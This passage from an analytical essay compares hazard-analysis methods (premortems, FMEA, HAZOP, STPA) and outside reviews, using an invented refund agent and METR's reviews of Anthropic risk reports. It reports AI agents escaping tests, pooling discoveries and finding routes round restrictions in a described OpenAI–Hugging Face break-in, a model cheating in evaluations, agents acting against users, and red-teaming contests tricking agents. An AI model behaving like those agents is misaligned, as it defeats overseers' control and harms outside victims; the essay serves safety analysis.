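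CFAR!Duncan speculates that the method works because people evolved to be good at making excuses, especially stories in which the failure is not their fault. If so, we would expect people to give outside causes, as Gandhi's participants did. The post, though, tells readers to consider both internal and external causes.

### Vivid stories and missing knowledge

Asking people to imagine a spectacular failure probably affects what they write. *Prototypical prospection* (2012) suggests that people tend to imagine a future event in its most typical form. A team asked to picture an AI disaster may therefore describe hackers taking over the agent and overlook a backup that stopped working in March. Once the dramatic causes are on the whiteboard, pruning bias also leads the team to underrate causes that aren't listed. A leader could add a second round with a dull premise, such as complaints that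 rose slowly for six months, but none of the trials tested this.

Klein's word "project" can also mislead a team, because a project can fail by being late or losing money, and most of his examples are of that kind. A team that wants a hazard list should assume that its system has hurt someone, and probably specify who, since people who never used the system are easy to forget.

A more basic limit is that a team can draw only on what its members know. At Uber, software engineers holding a premortem on their own might never have mentioned jaywalkers, but the car's operators very likely would have if they had been included. At OpenAI, a premortem before the July restart could have brought up the agents' messages only if someone who had seen them took part. A premortem would also do little about a warning that executives had already heard and set aside.

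Experiments with AI agents suggest the same limit. In *PreFlect* (2026), agents criticise their plans before acting on them. The paper warns that this criticism can become "overly speculative" without past experience to guide it, so the method gives agents patterns drawn from their own earlier errors. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict which factual questions their own forecasts would disagree on, for 59 basketball games and 15 other events. The predictions matched the real disagreements less often than a random shuffle would have. A premortem was one of several prompts used, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the premortem wording.

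Foresight worked better when guided by specific questions. *SIMMER* (2026) added a fixed set of checks to the prompt that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 received before it wrote a plan. Across 100 tasks, its plans had an average of 1.48 fewer failures each. Irreversible failures fell by about a third, from 0.55 per plan to 0.37. The model was the same in both conditions, so the checks must have led it to use knowledge it already had.

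## Does structured hazard analysis find more than an unaided list?

A fixed set of checks helped GPT-5.4 write better plans, and safety engineers have long used fixed questions to find hazards in chemical plants, aircraft and cars. In a structured hazard analysis, the analyst describes the system in a set form and then asks the same questions about every part, including the parts that seem safe. This could help a team that has run out of ideas, because its members don't have to remember what to ask next. It is hard to say how much it helps, because researchers have mostly compared these methods with one another rather than with unaided lists.

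### An unaided list for a refund agent

Take an invented online shop. Its customer-service agent reads messages, looks up orders and can issue refunds of up to $200 without asking anyone. Before release, the team spends 20 minutes at a whiteboard and lists five hazards:

- A customer talks the agent into a refund that the shop doesn't owe.
- The agent refunds the wrong amount.
- The agent refuses a refund that the shop does owe.
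- An impostor gets a refund for someone else's order.
- The agent insults a customer.

This is a reasonable start, but nobody on the team can tell what is missing.

### FMEA and HAZOP

For a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst needs a list of the system's components and the job each one does. The analyst asks how each component could fail, what could cause the failure and what its effect would be. The shop's order database, for example, could return an out-of-date record, and the agent could then refund an order that a human colleague had refunded an hour earlier. In the version used by Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, the analyst also scores each failure from 1 to 5 in three ways and multiplies the scores:

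risk priority number = severity × likelihood × difficulty of detection.

The result runs from 1 to 125, and the team can deal with the highest numbers first.

FMEA has two main weaknesses. The analyst considers one cause at a time, so the analysis can miss hazards that need several causes together. It also starts from a failure, so it can miss hazards that arise when nothing fails. For example, if the shop refunds customers as soon as they say they have posted a return, some will post nothing and keep the goods, even though the database, the agent and the payment system all worked correctly.

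A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) usually involves five or six people with different specialities and a leader. They divide the design into parts, state what each part should do, and use guide words to imagine departures from that intention. If the intention is "pay the customer the price of the returned item", then "no" suggests a customer who gets nothing, and "more" suggests one who gets too much. "Reverse" suggests that the agent could charge the customer's card again instead of crediting it, a failure nobody had written on the whiteboard.

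HAZOP can find hazards that don't involve a broken part, so it covers more than FMEA. But the team starts from what the designers intended. If that intention is wrong, as it is with the shop's refund policy, the shop can lose money even when the system works exactly as intended.

### STPA's four questions

Nancy Leveson, the critic of safety cases, developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) for systems that can do harm even when every part works as designed. The analyst first names the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. For the shop, one loss is money, and one hazard is that payments can go out without a valid claim.

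The analyst then draws a control structure, a diagram of who gives commands to whom and what information comes back. The shop's support manager sets the agent's refund limit and sees a weekly total. The agent sends refund commands to the payment system, which replies when it has paid.

The third step is to ask how each command could be unsafe. There are four questions, and the table applies them to "issue refund".

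| Question | Unsafe refund | On the whiteboard? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not given when needed? | The agent refuses a customer whom the shop owes money | Yes |
| Not given when needed? | The agent promises a refund but never sends the command | No |
| Given when harmful? | The shop owes the customer nothing | Yes |
| Given when harmful? | The customer's bank has already reversed the payment, so the shop pays twice | No |
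| Too early, too late or out of order? | The agent pays before the warehouse has checked the parcel | No |
| Too early, too late or out of order? | The agent pays before cancelling the order, so the goods still go out | No |
| Stopped too soon? | The agent refunds one of three returned items and closes the case | Only as "wrong amount" |
| Continued too long? | The agent repeats the command, and the shop pays several times | Only as "wrong amount" |

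Four of the eight entries are new. Another two make a vague entry specific enough to test.

In the last step, the analyst looks for ways each unsafe command could come about. The agent may have made a bad decision with the right information, or its information may have been wrong or late. The analyst also considers commands that never arrive or don't have the expected effect. For the repeated refund, suppose the payment system takes a minute to confirm a payment and the agent waits only ten seconds. Although nothing is broken, the agent gets no reply, wrongly concludes that the payment failed and tries again. The shop could fix this by numbering every refund and having the payment system reject a number it has already paid.

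The table does not include the insult from the whiteboard, because rudeness isn't a way of issuing a refund. To find it, the analyst would have to examine "send message" as a separate command and count an upset customer as a loss. The table also misses a forum where people share the wording that gets a refund out of the agent. No single refund would look unusual, so the analyst would find this problem only by asking about the manager's command, "lower the refund limit". The manager might not give that command when it's needed, because a weekly total doesn't show why refunds are rising.

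The fourth question poorly suits commands that finish instantly, such as a single refund. Sulaman and colleagues found only one hazard with it across the 14 commands of a car's braking system.

I wrote this example knowing the answers, so it illustrates the questions but doesn't show how often a real team would find as much by asking them. A careful HAZOP team could also have found the double payment using guide words.

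### Comparing the methods

The best-known experiment is by Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*. They trained 21 students at the University of Stuttgart, most of them taking master's degrees, in STPA, FMEA and fault trees. Three groups of seven analysed the software for train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-warning system. Each group used each method once, on a different system each time, and had up to two hours to write safety requirements, meaning things the software must or must not do. The students didn't know what the researchers expected to find.

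| Average per analysis | STPA | FMEA | Fault trees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of all reported requirements | 44% | 33% | 23% |
| Share of all types of requirement | 70% | 63% | 40% |
| Minutes taken | 116 | 94 | 88 |

In the first row, which Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call "recall", STPA's 44% looks like its share of the requirements that all three groups reported, rather than of all the requirements there were to find. The three unrounded averages add up to exactly 100%, and the sum would have been higher if the lists had overlapped and the researchers had counted each shared requirement once in the total. The figures therefore can't show how much all three groups missed. They also include the requirements that students reported whether or not those were correct.

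STPA produced about 36% more requirements than FMEA but took 23% longer, so it produced only about 10% more per minute. Each group submitted one joint list per task, so there were only three lists for each method. Fault trees were also at a disadvantage because the analyst has to start from a failure that someone has already named.

The study had no fourth group that listed hazards from a blank page in the same two hours, so it did not test whether structured analysis finds more than an unaided list.

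Sulaman and colleagues got a much more even result. The system they studied warns a driver of an impending collision and brakes if the driver doesn't react. Sulaman, then a doctoral student, had analysed it with STPA in 2014 and found 22 hazards. Beer, a software-testing consultant with decades of experience, later applied FMEA to the same documents without seeing Sulaman's results, and found 21. The researchers counted 30 distinct hazards, 13 found with both methods, 9 only with STPA and 8 only with FMEA.

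Their detailed matching gives slightly different numbers. Two of the STPA hazards each correspond to two FMEA entries. If each pair of entries counts once, the two methods share 11 hazards and STPA has 11 of its own. The capture–recapture formula from earlier then gives 22 × 19 / 11 = 38 hazards in total, so both analysts missed about eight. With the published counts, the estimate is about six. Both estimates are rough because the two methods direct attention to different things.

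Neither analyst found a hazard involving human error. Sulaman and colleagues suggest that the system has little human input. But the driver can override the automatic brakes, which switches off collision avoidance for that situation, so both analysts probably overlooked something here.

Because only one person used each method, the study can't separate the effects of the methods from those of the people. Beer might have found different hazards from Sulaman even if both had used STPA, just as seven teams chose different accident scenarios for one ammonia store. Still, Beer found many software hazards with FMEA, which is evidence against the claim that FMEA can't find them. STPA had a clearer advantage in identifying causes. Sulaman described them in more detail and more often included late or missing signals.

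Earlier comparisons had favoured STPA more strongly. In one that Sulaman and colleagues describe, Fleming, Leveson and others used STPA to find 19 safety requirements for an air-traffic procedure that were in neither of two official analyses. But people who had helped develop STPA ran many of these comparisons, and they had good reason to apply it carefully. Sulaman and colleagues also mention an experiment in which Stålhane and Sindre compared FMEA with misuse cases (short accounts of how someone could misuse a system). Misuse cases worked better for failures involving users, and FMEA for failures inside the system. A developer with time for two methods should probably choose two that start from different descriptions of the system.

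### Accidents that the plant's own analysis had missed

Real accidents are a better test than counting entries because they show whether a missing entry mattered. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, April 2026) describes a comparison by Jamal and colleagues at a fertiliser plant. An experienced HAZOP team had analysed the plant's carbon-dioxide removal system before it went into operation and produced 436 actions. A hydrogen fire later broke out, partly because nobody had required a certain gas valve to close when another unit shut down. None of the 436 actions covered this requirement.

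A second team then applied STPA to the same system and found the missing requirement. The team was less than half the size of the HAZOP team, had less than half the time and knew the plant less well. Its members didn't know about the fire and could use only information from before the plant started up.

This is impressive, and it bears much more directly on missed failures than the student experiment does. However, the researchers chose an incident that HAZOP had already missed, so HAZOP could not have come out ahead. Suppose HAZOP and STPA each catch 90% of the causes of later accidents, and their misses are independent. If a researcher picks an accident that HAZOP missed, STPA will catch its cause 90% of the time and look far better. A second HAZOP team might have done equally well. A fair comparison would also include accidents in plants that had relied on STPA.

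The people involved were not neutral either. Leveson invented STPA, and John Thomas, who wrote the method's handbook with her, appears to have co-written the study. Leveson doesn't say how many recommendations the STPA team made, so we can't tell how many false alarms came with the correct one.

Leveson's other main example is the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Workers were restarting a reactor after maintenance and warming it with ethylbenzene, a flammable liquid. The ethylbenzene reacted with the catalyst pellets inside, and the pressure rose until the reactor burst. The designers and operators had all believed this reaction was impossible. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had changed over the years and nobody had repeated the tests. Similar incidents had occurred at other Shell sites without an explosion.

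The safety equipment worked as designed. An automatic system closed an outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, where the plant burns off waste gas, but this also trapped the gas that was building up. An analyst using FMEA would have had no failed part to start from. An analyst using STPA would have examined the command "close the outlet" and asked when it would be harmful.

The false belief about the catalyst is a harder problem. In STPA, analysts look for ways operators or software could misjudge the state of the system, but an analyst who shares the misjudgement may see nothing to check. Leveson analysed Moerdijk after the explosion, using the official report, so her account doesn't show that an STPA team would have questioned the chemistry beforehand. Someone who knew about the incidents at the other sites probably would have questioned it.

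### Three methods applied to an AI laboratory

In June 2026, the month before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, four researchers from outside the leading AI companies published a structured analysis of a laboratory much like OpenAI's (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*). They modelled a generic company on public documents, mainly by OpenAI and Anthropic. They assumed that its staff used an AI coding agent with access to the company's own code, and that it had monitoring, code review and restricted test environments. They considered FMEA and HAZOP but used neither. They argued that FMEA deals poorly with hazards that arise between parts, and that HAZOP assumes a clear intention for each part and no adversary.

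Carlucci and colleagues began with STECA, a relative of STPA meant for systems that exist only as a written plan. They treated the companies' published safety frameworks as the plan and checked whether every command had someone to give it and some feedback. This turned up about 50 gaps. For instance, the documents mention a power to pause or restrict a model but don't name anyone who holds it, though they do name an officer who can approve early internal use of a model before a full audit. Carlucci and colleagues stress that a company may have filled such gaps internally without publishing the details.

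STPA itself produced eight hazards, including safeguards that lag behind the model's real abilities and an agent that works faster than its overseers can react. In the public documents, a person looks at a flagged session roughly 30 minutes after it ends. An agent that runs a command every ten seconds would run another 180 in that time, so staff might be right to order a shutdown but order it too late. The researchers turned each hazard into a requirement, which for the fast agent was to slow it down until oversight catches up.

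The third method, FRAM, is used to find problems that build up while everyone does their normal job. A reviewer who reads the agent's explanation before its code will tend to check the code against the explanation, and may miss what the explanation leaves out. Over several months, staff may also grant exceptions, drop alarms that never seem to catch anything and review more code per person. Each change is sensible, but together they weaken oversight. This resembles Vaughan's account of NASA, but the researchers had no data from inside a company to show that it was happening.

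### How well the analysis matched the July break-in

Several of these findings fit what happened at OpenAI, which had switched off some safeguards for its tests. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) and *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) both describe early signs that the company failed to act on.

The details fit less well. In the June analysis, safeguards fall behind when a company upgrades its model without updating the monitors, whereas OpenAI turned its safeguards off on purpose. The delay that worried the researchers was half an hour, but OpenAI's lasted weeks, mostly because people didn't see what the signs meant, which a faster alarm would not have fixed.

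Two less prominent findings are closer to what happened. One is that no one had been assigned the power to pause a model, and in August OpenAI was still writing rules on who could stop a run. The other is a scenario in which an agent blocked by a restriction finds another way round, which is roughly what the agents did after staff closed the first routes in July. But this was one of 35 scenario types, and nothing marked it as more urgent than the rest.

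The analysis also missed the most distinctive part of the incident, a group of agents pooling their discoveries. The researchers could not have found this because their diagram has only one AI agent. Their background description mentions that agents might communicate to get round restrictions and that models might discover unmonitored channels, but they left these possibilities out when they simplified the diagram.

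The June analysis doesn't count as naming this failure under the test of obviousness. It had a date and came from outsiders, but it described a generic company and didn't include any behaviour that OpenAI's staff could have tried to reproduce. Its eight hazards are also so broad that some overlap was likely. If each independently had a one in four chance of fitting any serious incident at an AI laboratory, at least two would fit about 63% of the time. The analysis would have been most useful to someone at OpenAI who knew about the May messages and applied the same questions to the actual test.

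Prompts from an earlier study would have been even less likely to help developers anticipate the group of agents. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) provides prompts to help developers find ways that people could lose control of an AI system. They cover each part of the control loop, from the controller's decisions and its picture of the situation to the equipment that carries out its commands and the sensors that report back. The researchers demonstrated the prompts on an imagined intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. They covered only a simple type of control loop and left systems with several AI agents, and systems that modify themselves, for later work, though developers have the least experience with these systems.

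### Is STPA worth the effort?

Leveson's main argument is that software, unlike a worn-out pump, usually causes harm by doing exactly what its developers told it to do, because they misunderstood what the system needed. Making each part more reliable won't correct that misunderstanding. Her method puts managers on the diagram, with their responsibilities and the information they receive, so an analyst can examine a bad decision the same way as a bad signal. A team can also start the analysis before the detailed design exists, when changes are still cheap.

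Applying STPA to the "push the nose down" command in Boeing's MCAS software would have required an analyst to ask what happens if MCAS gives the command because of a false reading, and what happens if it keeps giving it. A Boeing employee raised both concerns in 2016 without using STPA, but to no effect. A completed STPA table would have usefully recorded these questions for the next reviewer, but it wouldn't have guaranteed that anyone answered them.

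The objection that results depend on the analyst is well founded. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts would plausibly have drawn a different diagram and found different hazards, but they argue that STPA records these judgements so that others can check them. A reviewer can quickly see that the refund diagram has no warehouse on it, whereas the gaps in a whiteboard list are invisible. Two people could also draw the diagram separately and compare the results before anyone starts on the questions.

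The evidence on whether STPA takes more effort than other methods is mixed. STPA took the Stuttgart students longer than FMEA, but at the fertiliser plant it took less than half the time of HAZOP. Leveson says other industries have found STPA cheaper than standard methods, though she gives no figures and agrees that nobody has made a proper cost comparison with HAZOP. The work grows quickly. Carlucci and colleagues started with seven commands and derived 22 unsafe ones, then about 250 scenarios, with a language model doing much of the writing. An AI developer would have to revisit many of its scenarios with every new model.

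I find the objection about boundaries more serious. Carlucci and colleagues drew the boundary of their analysis around the company and listed six losses, including intellectual property, reputation and control of the company's own systems. Harm to another company counted only as a cause of bad publicity or legal trouble. They chose this boundary to keep the analysis manageable, but as a result a victim like Hugging Face appears only indirectly. A developer can largely avoid the problem by adding one more loss at the start, "our system harms someone outside the company", and following each command until it reaches such a person.

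With a long table, the team also risks finding the right hazard and then losing it among the others. STPA has no step for ranking hazards, and Carlucci and colleagues declined to rank theirs because they had no data on how often anything happened. FMEA has a ranking, but it can mislead. In Beer's analysis of the braking system, an attacker who feeds the car false measurements scored 5 for severity, the maximum, 1 for likelihood and 3 for difficulty of detection. The product was 15, the lowest of the 21 entries, below a warning display that fails to light up. Sorting by severity first would have put the attacker among the top six.

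## Do outside reviewers find what insiders miss?

Premortems and structured analyses can only draw on what their participants know, so a developer may gain more by bringing in different people. In an outside adversarial review, the reviewers try to find failures the developer has not listed or to refute its claims that the system is safe.

Outsiders could have an advantage in three ways. They may know something the team doesn't, such as how fraudsters work. They may have less reason to overlook a problem, because they have no launch to delay. And there are far more of them than a company could employ. A developer should work out which of these it lacks before choosing reviewers. A public contest, for example, brings in many people who know little about the company's plans, while a single consultant adds only knowledge.

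### Hackers, testers and browser flaws

The best evidence on the role of knowledge comes from software security. For *Hackers vs. Testers* (2018), Votipka and colleagues interviewed 25 people who look for security flaws, some in-house testers and some outside hackers. Both groups described similar ways of working, but they got different results, mainly because their experience had taught them different things about security. If that is right, giving in-house testers the hackers' procedures won't be enough without the hackers' experience.

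Interviews can't show what each group finds, but security reports for two web browsers can. In *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues compared valid reports from insiders and outsiders for Firefox and for Chromium, the open-source code behind Google Chrome. Outsiders submitted fewer than half of the reports for each browser. They sent in 12,221 for Chromium, compared with 13,137 from inside Google, and 1,837 of the 6,066 for Firefox.

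Chromium's insiders and outsiders did find different flaws. Insiders most often reported code that reads or writes outside its own area of memory, while outsiders most often reported code that uses memory it has already released. Outsiders also concentrated on the finished versions that the public uses, which accounted for 79% of their reports and 50% of the insiders'. That gap of 29 percentage points is not trivial, although with this many reports even a trivial gap would be statistically significant. Automated software may explain some of the difference, because the internal reports include flaws that it found.

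Outside reporters have blind spots too. They seldom mentioned the part of Firefox that attackers exploited most often. This finding is tentative, because Atefi and colleagues could identify only 18 exploited flaws in Firefox and 37 in Chromium, but it suggests that developers can't count on friendly outsiders to look where attackers do.

### What users noticed about faces

Some useful outside knowledge comes from personal experience rather than technical expertise. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, had found that face-detection software did not register her face until she put on a white mask. In *Gender Shades* (2018), she and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' products that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. They used 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The products got at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men wrong,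 but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

A developer who checks only the overall score could easily overlook such a gap. Suppose darker-skinned women make up 5% of a test set, and the product gets 35% of them wrong but only 1% of everyone else. The overall error is 0.05 × 35% + 0.95 × 1% = 2.7%, which looks excellent. To find the gap, the outsiders only had to suspect that the groups would differ and collect pictures that could show it, which required no access to the companies' code.

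A year later, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) reported in *Actionable Auditing* that all three companies had released better versions, which cut errors on darker-skinned women by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. But products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women, respectively. Nobody had measured these products' earlier versions in the same way, so they may have improved too. Still, neither company had fixed the problem, even though the published audit had described it in similar products.

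Ordinary users have also found faults that a company's own tests missed. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) examines several cases, including Twitter's tool for cropping photographs. In 2020 users posted pictures in which the tool kept a white face and cut out a black one. Twitter replied that it had tested for racial and gender bias before release and found none. It ran a larger study the next year and found a 4% departure from equal treatment in favour of white people and an 8% departure in favour of women. The users were right that there was a bias, but it was much smaller than the most widely shared examples suggested. People share striking failures and rarely post photographs that were cropped well, so their posts can reveal a fault without giving a reliable estimate of its size.

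These audits are history as far as the products are concerned.

### How much a crowd adds

Many companies recruit outsiders through bug bounties, which pay anyone who reports a genuine security flaw. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne, a website that runs bounties for other organisations. They found that

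number of finds ∝ (number of searchers)^1.10,

so twice as many searchers went with about 2.1 times as many finds.

This is surprising, because searchers should often find the same flaws. If each has a 20% chance of finding any given flaw, one searcher will find 20% of the flaws on average, and two will find only 36%. Maillart and colleagues take their result as support for a theory that every searcher has a different mix of skills and so tests the software differently. There are two reasons to be cautious about that interpretation. The data consist of rewards, so they probably leave out people who searched and found nothing. If so, every extra searcher in the data added at least one find by definition. Large products with many flaws may also attract more searchers.

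There is stronger evidence that each searcher runs out of finds. After a programme's opening rush, weekly finds fell roughly in proportion to *t*^−0.4, where *t* is the number of weeks since launch. By week 32 the rate was about a quarter of the first week's. Rewards rose for later finds, but not by enough to make up for the difficulty, and people moved to newer programmes. Maillart and colleagues therefore advise companies to focus on recruiting newcomers instead of keeping successful searchers. An AI developer that sends every new model to the same trusted panel is doing the opposite. It may have good reasons, such as secrecy, but the panel will probably find less each time unless the model has changed a lot.

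Crowds also send in many useless reports. Trail of Bits' *On Bounties and Boffins* (2019) reports that only 4–5% of the bug reports sent to the public programmes of Google, Facebook and GitHub qualified for payment, so staff had to read 20 to 25 reports for each one worth paying for. At half an hour each, that is 10 to 12 hours of reading per flaw, which is reasonable for a serious flaw but too long for a trivial one. Many of the other reports were duplicates or too minor to matter, rather than false alarms. Trail of Bits sells security consulting and was arguing that companies would do better to hire consultants, so it had an interest in making bounties look wasteful.

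Public red-teaming contests apply the same idea to AI. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest where participants made 1.8 million attempts to trick 22 AI agents into breaking their rules. More than 60,000 attempts (about 3%) worked, and nearly every agent broke most of the rules that participants targeted. The 97% that failed caused little trouble because the organisers could check most attempts automatically, but a safety team reading complaints by hand could not handle such a high failure rate.

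But the contest was not a good test of what developers leave off their lists, because the organisers had chosen the forbidden actions in advance, such as giving out private data, and participants looked for ways to produce them. A large contest at the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023 also gave participants set challenges. Such contests can show that a hazard the developer rated as unlikely is easy to trigger. To find a hazard nobody has named, organisers would have to offer prizes for harms outside the set list and pay people to judge them.

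### Appointed critics and real ones

A company that doesn't want to bring in outsiders can ask an employee to argue against the plan. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared this with real disagreement in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001). Each group discussed a problem with a member who either actually held a minority view or played one of three versions of a devil's advocate. The groups with a real dissenter came up with more and better solutions than those with any of the devil's advocates.

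One explanation is that people treat assigned objections as a performance, so they can answer them without wondering whether the colleague raising them might be right. Someone who keeps disagreeing despite the group's disapproval is harder to dismiss. A team may also feel it has dealt with the opposing view once a devil's advocate has spoken, much as QinetiQ's signature made the Nimrod's safety case look finished.

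An appointed critic can still be better than none. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of earlier experiments found that devil's advocates led to better decisions than an expert's unchallenged advice did. All of these experiments measured solutions or decisions in the laboratory, not hazards found in real systems, so they support seeking out people who disagree but don't show how many more hazards those people would find.

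Competitors should have a motive to find fault with each other's models. In summer 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, with some safeguards relaxed, and both published the results that August. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than it had expected to help with harmful requests in simulated conversations. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, which avoids mistakes but makes a model less useful. Both companies already tested for harmful help and invented facts, so the exchange mostly corrected their estimates of familiar hazards. Developers with similar training and products are also likely to share blind spots.

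### METR's objections to Anthropic's risk reports

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports in 2026. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) is the most informative for this question because it records objections that METR dropped as well as those it kept. Anthropic had argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to take actions of its own that contributed to a later catastrophe. It listed eight ways this could happen, including the model tampering with its successors' training data.

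METR did not add a ninth item to the list. It agreed that the overall risk was low if the risk was low for all eight, and that the risk was "very low but not negligible". But it found that the report had left out an assumption. The argument that the risk was low for one of the eight depended on no other major AI developer using Claude on a large scale, perhaps with weaker safeguards than Anthropic's. Anthropic's report from summer 2025 had stated this assumption, but the new one did not. Anyone could find the omission by comparing the two reports, but an employee who remembers the old one may not notice that the assumption is missing from the new one.

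METR also knew of misbehaviour that Anthropic had not caught in its assessment. In METR's own tests, Opus 4.6 cheated in 19 runs, compared with five for its predecessor, although METR had changed its equipment and how it detected cheating in between. The cases were not severe, but METR reasoned that if Anthropic had missed them, it could have missed others.

Another objection was about a staff survey. Anthropic reported that none of 16 employees thought the model could be made into a substitute for a junior researcher within three months. At first, three had said this was likely and two that it was already possible. Anthropic went back to those five, and all changed their answers. They may have misunderstood the question. But a company that rechecks only the worrying answers will miss the mistakes that make a model look safe. An outsider with no stake in the result is more likely to object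 to that.

METR listed 26 objections. It withdrew three after Anthropic explained something privately and reduced the seriousness of a fourth. In one case METR wanted a test score that Anthropic had left out, and Anthropic confirmed that the score was low. About one objection in nine therefore came from a lack of context. That false-alarm rate is low compared with a public bounty's, but METR's reviewers had an unredacted report and answers to more than two dozen questions. The true rate may also be higher, because Anthropic didn't necessarily accept the other 23 objections. Talking to insiders sometimes increased METR's doubts. After Anthropic disclosed that one of its experiments had a flawed method, METR became slightly more suspicious of the rest.

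Anthropic sent METR a revised report 20 days after the first. METR then removed two of its eight significant objections and six of its 15 minor ones. Six significant and nine minor objections remained, including the one about the missing assumption.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. This time it did find a gap in the threat model, which covered full automation but not the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research long before that. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because of evidence that had appeared since the release, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

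METR's March review had similarly relied on hindsight. METR wrote that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That was sensible reasoning in March, but it would not have helped whoever had to approve the release. At that point, the argument had the same weaknesses and there was no record of public use to offset them.

The latest disagreement is about a rating. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, accepts that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of mid-July was low, but METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Boeing's mistake with MCAS also concerned a rating, so it is useful for outsiders to check ratings as well as look for missing hazards.

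METR also has an advantage over any developer's staff because it can examine agents at several companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, with all four companies taking part. The report documents 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. An engineer at one company might dismiss a single escape from a test environment as an oddity, but that is harder to do after seeing similar cases at the other three.

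### What developers let reviewers see and publish

How much an outsider finds depends heavily on the terms the developer sets. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only Anthropic's internal report to work from for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called "relatively lightweight". The November review came with a second document, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), for which METR had far more access. The table compares these with the March review and an August investigation at OpenAI.

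| Review in 2026 | What the reviewers could use | The developer's power over the text | What it removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sabotage report, March | Unredacted report, answers to questions | Veto and redaction | Detail from one minor point |
| Misalignment section, October | Internal report only | Veto and redaction | Nothing |
| Research speed, November | Extensive internal data | Redaction | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |
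| OpenAI incident, August | Six days on site, over 1,000 transcripts | Redaction | Nothing important, apart from what the text notes |

Anthropic gave METR much more evidence in the autumn but let it publish much less of it. Anthropic said the redacted details could help other developers make faster progress, which is a reasonable concern. But the redactions mean that readers have to trust METR's judgement, and the review was meant to spare them from having to trust Anthropic's. METR was still able to publish its main conclusions freely and describe what was missing.

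*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out the terms of the August investigation that followed the break-in at Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days in OpenAI's offices with seven questions to answer, and concentrated on 7–13 July. Their scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, and the company's response. METR took no payment. OpenAI could redact anything that was not public, and it also suggested changes of emphasis and tone.

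The three reviewers had six days. Reading 1,000 transcripts by hand in that time, at eight hours a day, would have left them under nine minutes for each. They relied on language models for most of the reading, chiefly GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident. They could not run the prototype that was mainly responsible, because OpenAI had shut it down. According to The Decoder, METR had said in July that investigators should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data, and that a full investigation could take months.

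Some critics concluded that the investigation should not be called independent. OpenAI chose the scope, could cut the text, and can decide whom to invite next time, which gives any reviewer a reason to soften criticism. The critics compared it unfavourably with the NTSB, which can investigate a crash without the company's consent. However, the investigators published the restrictions prominently, and OpenAI twice invited them back when the data from their first visit proved inadequate. The investigation is better evidence about the week it covered than a company's own account would be, but it can't show whether OpenAI should have acted in May or June, because the investigators weren't allowed to examine that question.

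The dispute over METR's work at Anthropic is more personal. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators the sort of access employees have and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) replies that METR has too few staff and too many friends at Anthropic, and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties would have to decline the audit.

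Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the arrangement, which began in October. The company says evaluators should not own shares in it or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the first condition more clearly than the second. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, it accepts no compensation, but companies give it access to their models and free use of them. The same page lists 15 evaluations since 2023. The three that METR did without a developer's involvement were all of Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download. Outsiders need a developer's invitation to evaluate a closed model, especially an unreleased one.

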